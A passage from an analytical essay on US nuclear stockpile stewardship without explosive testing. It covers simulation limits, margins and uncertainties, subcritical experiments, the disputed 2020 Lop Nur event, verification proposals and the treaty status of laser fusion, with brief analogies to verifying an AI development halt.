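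The laboratories needed this speed largely because real warheads are not symmetrical. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), warheads contain irregularly shaped parts, and small disturbances can grow as the materials compress. Simulating these effects requires a three-dimensional grid of small cells. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by eight, and the time steps usually have to be half as long too, so the calculation takes about sixteen times as much work. A computer a million times faster therefore allows cells only about 32 times narrower. The same report says that directly simulating every relevant scale of length and time is still not feasible.

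Software and staff did not keep up with the hardware. Charles McMillan, the director of Los Alamos, recalled at the 2015 conference that his laboratory had not known how to do the necessary calculations on the new machines. The review from the early 2010s found that the team for each large program at Livermore had shrunk from about 25 people to 17 since the mid-2000s, while its work had increased. At both design laboratories, much of how the programs worked was known only to the people who had written them, so stewardship still depended on knowledge that could be lost when people retired.

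### The missing energy

Simulation has explained at least one result that testing had not. In the 1960s, Livermore developed its first two-dimensional simulations of how matter and radiation move inside an exploding weapon. When designers applied them to real tests, some of the energy seemed to be missing, which would violate a basic law of physics. Further tests let designers measure the discrepancy under different conditions and correct for it, but did not reveal the cause. The problem became more serious after 1992, because designers could no longer check their corrections against new explosions.

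Péczeli and Goodwin write that a scientist from the generation trained after testing finally identified the cause. The solution combined detailed simulations, implosion experiments without a nuclear explosion, and studies of matter at very high energies. Péczeli and Goodwin conclude that measuring this effect will never require another nuclear test. In an archived press kit, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory claims the first three-dimensional, quantitative model of the energy balance in an exploding weapon.

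The National Academies review was more cautious. The people who wrote the programs told its committee that the programs could not yet reliably predict some key phenomena, including energy flows, without being calibrated to experiments for each problem. Scientists may have understood the cause of the missing energy but been unable to calculate all its effects. Outsiders cannot judge this, because the physics is secret and the public accounts come from people who work or worked at Livermore.

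Péczeli and Goodwin also describe a weapon, which they do not name, that failed badly in a development test. The designers could not tell why from the test, so they raised the weapon's yield until it passed another test. The original flaw remained, and the weapon caused trouble for years until the laboratories used the tools of stewardship to find the cause and correct it. The case shows how a successful test could create false confidence.

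Frank Klotz, who headed the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, made a broader claim in 2015. He said the country understood how warheads work and age in more detail than explosive testing could have shown, and Miller agrees. The claim is plausible for existing warheads, since the laboratories can now measure processes that test instruments could not observe. It does not show that they could predict how a very different warhead would perform, because they would have no old tests of it for comparison.

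### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories decide whether a warhead is good enough using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The margin is the gap between the performance designers expect in the worst conditions and the point at which the weapon would fail. The uncertainty is how far off either estimate might be. If the margin divided by the uncertainty is well above 1, the weapon should work even if the estimates are as wrong as the designers think they could be.

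Péczeli and Goodwin compare this to designing a suspension bridge, which nobody tests by loading it until it collapses. Engineers imagine a hurricane and an earthquake striking at once, after a century of corrosion, with stationary lorries covering the whole span. They make the bridge stronger than that would require, in case they have overlooked something. In a warhead, one important margin is the energy the primary releases beyond what is needed to set off the secondary.

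In an invented example, a primary must release 70 units of energy, and designers expect at least 100 in the worst conditions. The margin is 30 and the uncertainty is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Years later, ageing has reduced the expected energy to 90 and the margin to 20, but better data have cut the uncertainty to 8. The ratio is now 2.5, so the laboratory has better grounds for relying on the warhead even though it has become weaker.

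| Invented case | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| Aged warhead, no better data | 20 | 15 | 1.3 |
| Aged warhead, better data | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Aged warhead, better data, changed design | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The last row shows that better data can help a government alter its warheads as well as preserve them. If the laboratory is satisfied with a ratio of 2, it needs a margin of only 16, so it can make a change that reduces the margin by 4 units, perhaps to add a safety feature or save weight. Alternatively, it can keep the margin at 20 and accept a change whose effects it understands less well, as long as the uncertainty stays at or below 10. Miller acknowledges this use when he writes that the new capabilities help decide "how extensive modifications of previously tested designs can be".

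Evaluation under an AI halt could have a similar effect. If it made a model's failures easier to predict, an armed force could use the model for the same tasks with more confidence, or give it harder tasks with as much confidence as before.

The laboratories can also increase the margin itself. The 2002 committee urged them to do so with measures that past tests had validated, such as replacing a short-lived gas in the primary more often. Another committee's report, the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), made an "adequate ratio of performance margins to uncertainties" one of its conditions for sustaining the stockpile.

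Estimating the uncertainty is difficult. Laboratory staff showed the National Academies reviewers how a simulated implosion changed when they varied the numbers within a physical model, replaced the model with another, or altered the numerical method, for example by using smaller cells. All three changes affected the result, but varying the numbers had the smallest effect, even though the laboratories' original approach had concentrated on it. The reviewers also learned that a newer model of how a material responds to pressure had given less accurate results than the one it replaced. If such an error meant that the uncertainty in the invented example was really 16 instead of 8, the ratio for the aged warhead would be 1.25, but the laboratory would still believe it was 2.5.

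### How far a design can move from past tests

The test archive limits how far designers can trust their simulations. The 2023 committee wrote that the programs still relied heavily on calibration with old test data and were "not predictive outside the range of the data". It said the programs might become invalid if a weapon's design or manufacture changed, or even as the weapon aged. Miller, writing two years later, puts more emphasis on how much calibration the laboratories have removed. But he still considers stewardship valid only for changes that past tests support well and that leave enough margin.

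The National Academies studies of 2002 and 2012 drew the same distinction between maintaining warheads and inventing them. The 2002 committee doubted that stewardship could certify new designs as confidently as before, even if the large new facilities met all their goals, so it did not expect the facilities to undermine the treaty. Ten years later, the National Research Council found that the technical capabilities for maintaining the stockpile without tests were better than the 2002 report had anticipated. The improvement applied to existing warheads, not new types of weapon, and the finding depended on sufficient resources and a national commitment, according to a Department of Energy brochure (2015).

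Designers who stay close to past tests still have some freedom, because the United States tested many designs that it never deployed. In 1999 Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, told the Senate that the country could turn some of them into weapons with new military capabilities without further testing. He mentioned proven designs of lower yield as one possibility.

Miller says the laboratories have so far mainly refurbished tested warheads, and compares the results to a restored 1980s Chevrolet. The laboratories are just beginning to consider designs that would be similar in size, weight and yield to those they have tested but differ in some details. Certifying these is harder than extending the life of an old warhead but easier than certifying a new concept. As designers gain confidence in small departures, they may propose larger ones, and no physical threshold marks where they should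 stop.

Fusion research shows the risk of trusting simulations too far. When Livermore planned the laser at its National Ignition Facility, the best simulations suggested it could ignite fusion fuel. It had not done so by 2016, and Reis and colleagues explain that tiny imperfections distorted the fuel capsules much more than scientists had expected. The scientists could repeat the experiment until they found what the simulations had missed, but under a test ban, designers of a new warhead could not do this with the complete device.

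### The argument for testing again

Some experts think the laboratories have become too confident even about old warheads. John Hopkins and David Sharp, retired Los Alamos scientists who had worked on nuclear tests, argued in 2018 that the scientific basis for judging American warheads was eroding. They wanted new tests to check the simulations. Péczeli and Goodwin reply that few people in the technical community share this view, and that another explosion would add little to the laboratories' confidence.

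In September 2025 Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, made a broader case, which Miller's paper quotes and answers. Schneider compares stewardship to putting a new aircraft into service without flying it. He calls certification "a quasi-political exercise" and says the laboratories have developed vested interests. He also thinks testing would be cheaper. In his view, one year's running costs for the ignition laser would be enough to ensure that the stockpile worked.

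Miller answers the comparison with aircraft well by pointing out that, even in the testing era, the United States almost never tested a warhead in the way it intended to use it. He is also persuasive about cost. The laser costs about $400 million a year to run, while the 1985 testing budget would be about $1.65 billion in today's money. That is about half of the $3.28 billion he says the laboratories' parent agency has for all its research, testing and engineering. He expects that new regulations would make testing even more expensive.

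Miller's reply about vested interests is less convincing, because it relies on his own experience of how rigorous the reviews are. He belonged to the team that planned stewardship and later ran one of the laboratories it funds. On the other hand, he has not always opposed testing. In March 1992 he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent until the laboratories had found other ways to maintain the weapons and the expertise of their staff, which he now believes they have done.

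Miller also accepts part of the critics' concern. He considers overconfidence the main risk for the laboratories and writes that the skills needed for major changes to warheads have atrophied. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would help, because they would probably succeed and make designers even more confident. He thinks only a large programme that attempted difficult designs, and allowed some to fail, would correct overconfidence, and that the country does not need one. Instead, he proposes an outside review with access to all the secret data, which he says last took place in 1999. Such a review would also be the best available answer to Schneider's charge, since the public evidence cannot show whether the yearly assessments deserve the trust that presidents place in them.

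In October 2025, the month after Schneider's paper appeared, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume. His officials have not claimed that the warheads require it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. He added that the president might have "other reasons" to test. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Christopher Yeaw, the State Department's senior arms control official, has justified preparations for testing by pointing to suspected secret tests in China.

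## Subcritical experiments and the zero-yield dispute

Yeaw's suspicions concern Lop Nur, China's old nuclear test site. China, Russia and the United States kept their test sites open after they stopped testing, and still do weapons research there. In Nevada, scientists set off chemical explosives around plutonium. The test ban allows this as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction starts, but outside observers can't reliably tell whether one has. Since 2019, American officials have accused both Russia and China of breaking that limit.

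### What a subcritical experiment measures

In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress plutonium or uranium, and scientists choose the arrangement and quantities so that no chain reaction can sustain itself, as NNSS's *Stockpile Stewardship* explains. (NNSS, the Nevada National Security Sites, runs the American test site.) X-ray images taken during the few microseconds of the experiment show how the metal moves, how its density changes and how evenly it collapses.

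The term "zero yield" is slightly misleading, because some atoms still split. If each fission causes *k* others on average, and *k* is below 1, a chain started by one fission averages 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total before it dies out. At *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and at *k* = 0.9 it is 10. The zero-yield standard allows the small amount of nuclear energy that such a chain releases.

Some of the experiments have a practical use in manufacturing. The 2004 Armando experiment compared cast and wrought plutonium, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*. Such a comparison can help a laboratory judge whether pits made by a new process will behave like the old ones.

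Gibson (2025) interviewed several people who work on the experiments for *Answers from underground*, an article in Los Alamos's own magazine. The physicist Chris Frankle told her that, without full tests, the experiments are the only source of "ground truth" on plutonium compressed by explosives. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group outside the laboratories, supports the interviewees' claim that the newer equipment can reveal more detail about plutonium than a single test explosion could.

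NNSS says the experiments are meant to keep existing warheads reliable. But Gibson reports that the data also help scientists evaluate new designs, and Russ Olson, who manages the Los Alamos experiments in Nevada, told her that his colleagues were "evaluating new concepts". The experiments can therefore widen the range of designs a laboratory is willing to consider, but they cannot show that a complete new weapon works, because they stop before the chain reaction that produces the yield.

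### Thirty-four experiments under the desert

The underground laboratory was originally a site for nuclear tests. In 1968 workers drilled two shafts for an explosion that never took place, and in 1990 a full nuclear test was held in a tunnel they had added later. After the moratorium began, Ron Cosimi, a Los Alamos engineer, suggested using the tunnels for a new kind of experiment. He told Gibson that the early ones produced less sophisticated data than today's but helped "keep the testing capability alive". This suited one of Clinton's safeguards, which required the United States to remain able to test.

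The PULSE laboratory, called U1a until 2024, has about three kilometres of tunnels and chambers some 300 metres underground. According to the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), it is the only place in the United States where scientists can perform subcritical experiments with plutonium in weapons-relevant quantities. At first, scientists carried out each experiment in a small chamber cut into the tunnel wall, then sealed the chamber permanently. Later they lowered the devices into holes in the tunnel floor. They now use a steel vessel that contains the plutonium, so they can reuse the room. After the experiment, they move the vessel to the end of a tunnel and entomb it in concrete. They also still use Cygnus, a pair of X-ray machines installed in 2003 for one experiment.

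The United States had conducted 33 subcritical experiments since 1997 when GAO, the audit office of Congress, published *Program Management Improvements Would Benefit U.S. Efforts to Build New Experimental Capabilities* (2023). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, announced on 16 May 2024 that the 34th, the first in a series called Nimble, had taken place two days earlier (NNSA, 2024). The average is about five experiments every four years, but the pace has been uneven. The May experiment was the first since September 2021, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, which follows nuclear issues from Japan.

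Officials at the test site said the next subcritical experiment would happen in April 2025. The agency's acting head did not respond when a trade publication asked whether it had, according to Exchange Monitor's *Trump* (2025), so the latest public count in November 2025 was still 34. Los Alamos has scheduled experiments into 2032 and wants to run them more often.

### The gap and the machine to close it

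In 2014 the laboratories concluded that they did not know enough about how plutonium behaves late in an implosion, when explosives have compressed it most. JASON reviewed the problem two years later and found that the margins of all current warheads were adequate, but that ageing and remanufacture might increase the uncertainties. It also found that "a gap exists" in the American ability to carry out and diagnose subcritical experiments, according to extracts published by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). JASON thought that scientists needed X-ray images for this work and that the machines in Nevada were inadequate.

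The agency's answer is Scorpius, an accelerator about 120 metres long. It will fire four pulses of electrons in quick succession to produce a series of X-ray images of the last part of an implosion. A companion instrument, Zeus, will send a burst of neutrons into the plutonium as the explosives compress it. The neutrons will split some atoms, and detectors will use the resulting gamma rays to measure how close the metal came to criticality. GAO gave the agency's estimates as of March 2023:

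| Part of the programme | Estimated cost | Planned completion (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpius | $1.8 billion | 2030 |
| Tunnels and services for Scorpius | $610 million | 2027 |
| Zeus and its tunnels (the remainder) | about $0.1–0.2 billion | 2030 |
| Total | $2.5–2.6 billion | 2030 |

Design changes had already delayed Zeus by two years and required more mining. In October 2025 Gibson wrote that Scorpius should be working in the early 2030s, which would be at least 16 years after the laboratories identified the gap.

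GAO attributes the need for these machines to ageing and to changes engineers have made while modernising warheads. Data from the old tests do not fully reflect either. The stewardship programme has therefore created some of its own demand for experiments, because each lawful change to a warhead makes it less like the designs that were tested.

### A boundary that outsiders cannot see

A hydronuclear experiment, which zero yield forbids, can use the same materials, explosives and tunnels as a subcritical one, but *k* rises above 1 for an instant, so the number of fissions grows until the plutonium flies apart. Since the chemical explosives also release energy, a distant seismometer might record much the same signal with or without a nuclear yield of 1.8 kilograms of TNT, the limit the United States had wanted in the treaty talks. Monitors also look for radioactive gases, but a sealed vessel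 can contain them.

The CTBTO's network of monitoring stations is designed for much larger explosions. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, CTBTO head Robert Floyd has said that the network can detect events consistent with a nuclear explosion of 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Pentagon wanted a similar threshold, 500 tons, in 1995. Governments chose zero yield instead, which outlawed a wide range of explosions that the network might miss. The network often records smaller tremors, but identifying their cause is harder.

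A state can make a nuclear test harder to detect by setting off the device in a large underground chamber, a technique seismologists call decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the device sits tightly against the rock, which carries much of the shock wave to distant sensors. In a chamber, the empty space around the device weakens the shock before it reaches the rock, so a large explosion can look like a small one. NNSA (2026) compares this to a stealth aircraft, which appears smaller on radar than it is.

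Inspectors could look for other evidence at the site, but members cannot request short-notice inspections until the treaty is in force, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) notes. Until then, a government that suspects a very small explosion has to rely on its own intelligence, which it will probably not want to publish.

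### The accusations against Russia

Russia's test site is on Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990. Little is publicly known about the work there. Exchange Monitor reports that satellite images show Russia expanding its facilities. It also reports that the State Department accused Russia in 2022 of violating the zero-yield standard by conducting critical nuclear tests, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency made similar allegations in 2019.

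Russia says it has kept to its moratorium. Satellite images can show new buildings and tunnel entrances but not whether plutonium inside a tunnel became critical. Outsiders would need measurements from the experiments to check that, and neither government has published any.

Russia has also voiced suspicion of the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov suggested on 10 October 2023 that the United States might be preparing for something at its Nevada site, shortly before the Duma voted to withdraw Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

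### The tremor of June 2020

The accusation against China is more specific. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control and international security, said China had conducted a "yield-producing" explosion at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. He said the Chinese military had used decoupling to hide it, as reported in NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*.

Yeaw, who holds a doctorate in nuclear engineering, gave details later that month at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw said the data did not fit an earthquake or a mine blast, and there was "very little possibility" of anything other than "a singular explosion".

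Floyd was much less certain. The station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far below the level at which the CTBTO's network can reliably identify a nuclear test. He said nobody could determine the cause with confidence from these data alone. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said the United States was inventing excuses to resume its own testing.

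The American claim is true only if the tremor came from an explosion, the explosion was nuclear, and a chain reaction sustained itself. Yeaw's public evidence mainly supports the first point. Seismologists can often recognise an explosion because it pushes rock outward in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. But a chemical explosion also pushes rock outward, and China could have set one off at Lop Nur for a lawful experiment, as the United States does in Nevada.

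Decoupling, which muffles an explosion, makes the claim even harder to test. The faint signal could have come from a muffled nuclear explosion of considerable yield or from a small chemical charge in solid rock. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, and American intelligence agencies may know more than they have published. Philipp Rombach and Christian Wirth, at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, still treated the accusation as unconfirmed in *Sprengstoff für die internationale Sicherheit* (2026).

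Other evidence about Lop Nur is also ambiguous. Satellite images show new tunnels and storage areas, according to B1 TV's *China bănuită de un test nuclear secret*, a Romanian news report, but tunnels would be useful for both lawful and forbidden experiments. Specialists have discussed subcritical experiments there since at least 2009, when Jeffrey Lewis wrote about them on the blog Arms Control Wonk. China has a stronger technical motive to cheat than the United States because its test archive is much smaller. But Washington wanted to bring China into talks on a replacement for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired on 5 February 2026, and an accusation that month added to the pressure on Beijing. The public record supports a suspicion that something exploded at Lop Nur, but it does not establish that China broke the test ban.

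### Testing "on an equal basis"

Trump's October 2025 announcement did not make clear what he wanted to test. He instructed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people took Trump to mean explosive tests, and others missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the Secretary of Defense did not resolve the question.

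Energy Secretary Wright said the government was planning "noncritical explosions" to check the other parts of a weapon, and that people in Nevada need not worry about seeing a mushroom cloud. Exchange Monitor took this to mean subcritical experiments, which the United States was already conducting. But when a CBS interviewer asked Trump why it needed nuclear tests, he said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that he did not want to lead "the only country that doesn't test".

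The phrase "equal basis" makes American policy depend on what other countries are doing. If Russia and China conduct only subcritical experiments and missile flights, the United States has already matched them. If they have set off very small nuclear explosions, as American officials claim, equality could mean that the United States does the same. A president who accepted the intelligence could then break the zero-yield rule and say he was only restoring balance, although the public could not check the claim.

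China's foreign ministry responded to Trump's remarks by saying that China had abided by its commitment to suspend nuclear testing. Russia has promised to match any American test. On 15 November 2026, its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged the nuclear powers to observe their moratoria strictly, but said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Russia would have to take "adequate and proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or another state tested.

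Experts interviewed by Defense News expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up on nuclear knowledge (Losey, 2025). The number of tests each country has already conducted supports this argument. A few more explosions would add little to the American record of 1,030 tests, but ten would increase the Chinese total by more than a fifth, and China could observe them with far better instruments than it had for its last test in 1996.

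The administration has also tried to improve its ability to detect other countries' hidden tests. On 30 September 2026, scientists detonated chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site to study how a decoupled explosion appears to sensors. They measured ground motion, sound too low for people to hear, electromagnetic signals and the movement of tracer substances. In its announcement, NNSA presented the alleged Chinese test as a fact the United States had "determined". Matthew Napoli, a senior NNSA official, later said that the team had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres underground to imitate a hidden test, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Better data of this kind should make decoupling a less dependable way to hide explosions, but they probably cannot show whether a very small explosion was slightly above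 or below criticality.

In November 2026, Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, made a different argument for testing. He told a New York Times conference that the country no longer knew how its electronics would survive a nuclear attack. He said that engineers' models date from when transistors were thousands of times larger, and that he was not confident in his own products even when he followed the protection guidelines. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing* (2026), a sympathetic account on a conservative opinion site, reports that he fears an adversary could use a high-altitude explosion to disable American forces.

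Luckey has identified a real limit of stewardship, because subcritical experiments do not show how a nuclear explosion affects a telephone or a radar. But American tests after 1963 took place underground, and an underground test would not reproduce the effects of an explosion in space on a whole electricity grid. The United States would have to abandon the 1963 treaty as well as the current moratorium to observe those effects directly. Engineers could test individual devices with radiation machines and electrical pulses, which the test ban allows.

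### How lawful work feeds suspicion

The Arms Control Association had warned after Ryabkov's remarks that a government might mistake a subcritical experiment or a chemical explosion at a test site for a forbidden test, or falsely claim that it was one. News headlines have already confused them. When the United States set off chemical explosives in Nevada in October 2023, the Greek news site Protothema ran the headline *US conducts nuclear test in Nevada hours after Russian move*, although the article described a chemical experiment. Türkiye Gazetesi's headline about the explosion of September 2026 also called it a nuclear testing move. Specialists can also blur the distinction. *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) reports the agency's statement that no self-sustaining chain reaction occurred, but then calls subcritical experiments "very low-yield nuclear test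 explosions".

Governments have better information than newspapers, but permitted work makes it harder for them, too, to tell whether a state is cheating. If the nuclear powers had closed their test sites, as Iran proposed in the 1990s, new tunnels at Lop Nur or Novaya Zemlya would have been strong evidence of a violation. Because lawful experiments also need tunnels, explosives and plutonium, a cheating state can plausibly claim that its work is permitted, and even a truthful claim is difficult to prove. The laboratories' interest in new designs gives rivals another reason to suspect cheating.

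However, permitted work explains only part of the dispute. The United States says it has evidence of actual nuclear yields, and if this is correct, Russia and China created the problem by breaking the rules. Trump also seemed to confuse different kinds of test. He cited an announced Russian test as a reason for American ones, and his interviewer replied that Russia had recently tested missiles and other delivery systems, not warheads. Rivalry over China's growing arsenal would have produced mistrust even if every test site had closed. Most likely, the permitted work made existing suspicions hard to disprove, and the lack of inspections let them last for years.

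### What visits to test sites could settle

As one remedy, Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear security agency, offered in June 2023 to work on an arrangement in which countries would observe one another's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. Marvin Adams, her deputy for defence programmes, said the visitors should measure the experiment's output of neutrons and gamma rays, which drops off very quickly if there is no self-sustaining reaction.

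The arithmetic of chain reactions shows why this could work. If *k* stays at 0.9 for 50 generations of fissions, the last generation will be about half of one per cent of the size of the first. If *k* stays at 1.1, the last generation will be about 117 times as large as the first. Real experiments are more complicated because *k* changes as the metal moves, but a detector close to the vessel could pick up a difference that a seismometer hundreds of kilometres away could not. Visitors would not need to see the shape of the device, but they would need to trust the detector, and the host would want to be sure that it did not collect secrets.

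This sort of dispute has been resolved before. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it stalled in the US Senate during the Reagan administration because of arguments over Soviet cheating, as Michael Krepon recalled in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the treaty entered into force two years later. Those explosions were large and the host announced them in advance, which made the task easier than detecting a tiny yield that a government wants to hide.

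The main weakness of Hruby's proposal is that observers could confirm that the experiments they attended were subcritical, but a state could conduct a forbidden one in another tunnel after they left. Regular visits would still make cheating harder, especially if each state had to declare all its tunnels and announce every experiment. The United States could announce its own experiments without waiting for an agreement. In November 2023 it let outside experts visit the room where it carries out subcritical experiments, but its silence about the experiment planned for April 2025 weakens its case for openness.

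Visits to future experiments would not resolve the argument about June 2020 either. China would have to let inspectors examine the suspected site, where a nuclear explosion of any size would probably have left radioactive traces in the rock or the chamber. China is not yet obliged to accept such an inspection and has little reason to volunteer for one while the United States threatens to test.

An AI halt would create a similar problem if permitted evaluations and forbidden training runs could use the same computers. An observer outside a data centre might see how much electricity it used but not what the machines were computing. Following Adams's method, governments could look for a measurement that distinguishes permitted from forbidden work and reveals little else, such as a tamper-proof record of how many operations a training run used. They should agree on this measurement before the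 halt begins. The nuclear powers postponed the question in 1996, and by June 2024 American, Chinese and Russian officials had still not held technical talks about observing subcritical experiments, according to Kimball.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Mutual visits to test sites would be a modest subject for that dialogue, because none of the three countries would have to give up a weapon or ratify the treaty.

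## The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, a laser the size of a football stadium at Livermore, was built to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which subcritical experiments must stop short of. The reaction is fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy, rather than fission. The United States maintains that the test ban allows the facility's fusion experiments, whose official purposes range from certifying warheads to studying stars.

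### How the laser starts a fusion reaction

GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), an audit of American fusion facilities, describes how the National Ignition Facility produces fusion. Technicians place a tiny capsule of frozen deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, inside a small gold cylinder. In a few billionths of a second, 192 laser beams strike the cylinder and fill it with X-rays. The X-rays compress and heat the capsule until its nuclei begin to fuse into helium. Each fusion releases energy, which heats the fuel further and causes more nuclei to fuse. GAO defines ignition as the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivered. Physicists call the ratio of energy released to energy delivered the gain.

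These experiments are useful to weapon scientists because most of a warhead's energy comes from matter at extreme temperatures and densities. Rowberg's briefing for Congress, *The National Ignition Facility* (2001), explained that an igniting capsule should reach temperatures and pressures similar to a weapon's, although it would release at least a million times less energy. Scientists can therefore use these capsules to check parts of their simulations that no other permitted experiment can test. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) adds that compressing a capsule with X-rays is closer to the physics of a weapon than aiming the lasers directly at it. But a capsule can't show whether the parts of a particular warhead will work together.

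### Late to open and later to ignite

The Department of Energy first expected to finish the laser in 2002. By 1997 it estimated the cost at about $1.2 billion, or $2.03 billion including related research. In March 1999 Livermore's managers realised they had underestimated how clean the laser had to be during assembly, but the Secretary of Energy did not hear about the problem until August. Workers completed the facility in March 2009. It cost $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010).

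The laboratory then had until 30 September 2012 to achieve ignition. The day before the deadline, the New York Times reported that the project had cost more than $5 billion and had not worked (Broad, 2012, *So Far Unfruitful, Fusion Project Faces a Frugal Congress*).

Ignition came ten years later, in December 2022, when the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. The record as of March 2026 was set on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report (2026) attributes that result to a better target and improved laser delivery.

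These figures leave out the energy needed to run the laser, which GAO puts at about a hundred times what reaches the target. On that basis, even the record shot produced only about 4% of the energy it used. Debris from the laser's shots has also damaged the optics nearest the target, so the operators have temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules.

### Whether ignition is a nuclear explosion

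The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions but does not define the term. The American argument that the treaty allows laser fusion rests on a statement the United States made in 1975, at a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The statement covered energy sources that use lasers or particle beams to start reactions in millimetre-sized pellets, inside a vessel that contains the energy without being destroyed. The United States declared that such a source was not a "nuclear explosive device". In its commentary on the test ban, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, the State Department applies the same reasoning to the National Ignition Facility by name and concludes that its energy releases are not nuclear explosions.

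Critics reply that the United States relied on the wrong treaty. In a talk at the United Nations, *Legality of laser fusion under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, Zerriffi (2000) pointed out that the NPT stops most states from having nuclear explosive devices, whereas the test ban prohibits explosions. An explosion could take place inside a laser building even though the building is clearly not a bomb. Zerriffi also expected the laser to release the equivalent of tens of pounds of TNT, well above the four pounds (1.8 kilograms) that the United States had once wanted to allow for fission experiments.

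Converting the energy releases into TNT shows how far his prediction has come true:

| Experiment | Fusion energy (megajoules) | TNT equivalent (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|
| First ignition, December 2022 | 3.15 | 0.75 |
| Record, April 2025 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Planned upgrade, from 2032 | more than 30 | more than 7 |
| Possible later facility | more than 200 | more than 48 |

The record shot was the first to exceed the old American limit for fission experiments, and a fission experiment with the same yield would break the treaty.

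This comparison does not prove that laser fusion is illegal. The zero-yield rule for fission also depends on the kind of reaction, because its dividing line is criticality. Governments would need an equivalent line to treat fusion the same way. Zerriffi's institute proposed ignition, though he admitted that this definition was imperfect. By that test, the December 2022 experiment was a nuclear explosion, even though it released less than half the energy the old limit allowed.

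The American position also has a difficulty with containment, because a strong enough vessel could contain a very small fission explosion, which the United States agrees is illegal. The 1975 statement covers pellets of fissionable material as well as fusion fuel, so it does not simply separate fusion from fission. The exemption depends on the pellet's size and how the reaction starts, and it sets no limit on the energy released.

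The United States has a better argument from other governments' behaviour than from the wording. The National Research Council describes the 1975 statement as unilateral but notes that nobody opposed it. When Germany signed the test ban, it declared that it understood the treaty to permit this research (Jones and von Hippel, 1998, *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT*). Negotiators also saw India's proposal, which would have outlawed laser fusion, and did not adopt it.

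In *Nuclear Fusion “Breakthrough”?*, written after the first ignition, the lawyer Burroughs (2023) argues that the treaty on its face prohibits such experiments. He concedes that critics are not in a strong position to claim an indisputable violation, partly because the confidential negotiating record might show that other states accepted the American view. Members could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion once the treaty is in force. Until then, the American reading will probably prevail because so few governments have challenged it.

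The weapons laboratories also tried to widen the exemption. During the Clinton administration's internal debate, they argued that if lasers and particle beams were allowed to start small fusion explosions, other and perhaps cheaper devices should be too. Arms control officials feared that some of these devices, unlike a giant laser, could become transportable weapons. *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* (Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, 1998) reports that the two sides reached a stalemate. The administration told the Senate that the treaty allowed laser fusion "and similar experiments" but did not define "similar". Jones and colleagues saw no immediate danger of an attractive new weapon, but they thought it imprudent to leave the laboratories without guidance. They proposed an interim ban on using tritium in fusion experiments driven by chemical explosives, because fusion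 without tritium is very hard to ignite.

### What the laser has achieved for weapons

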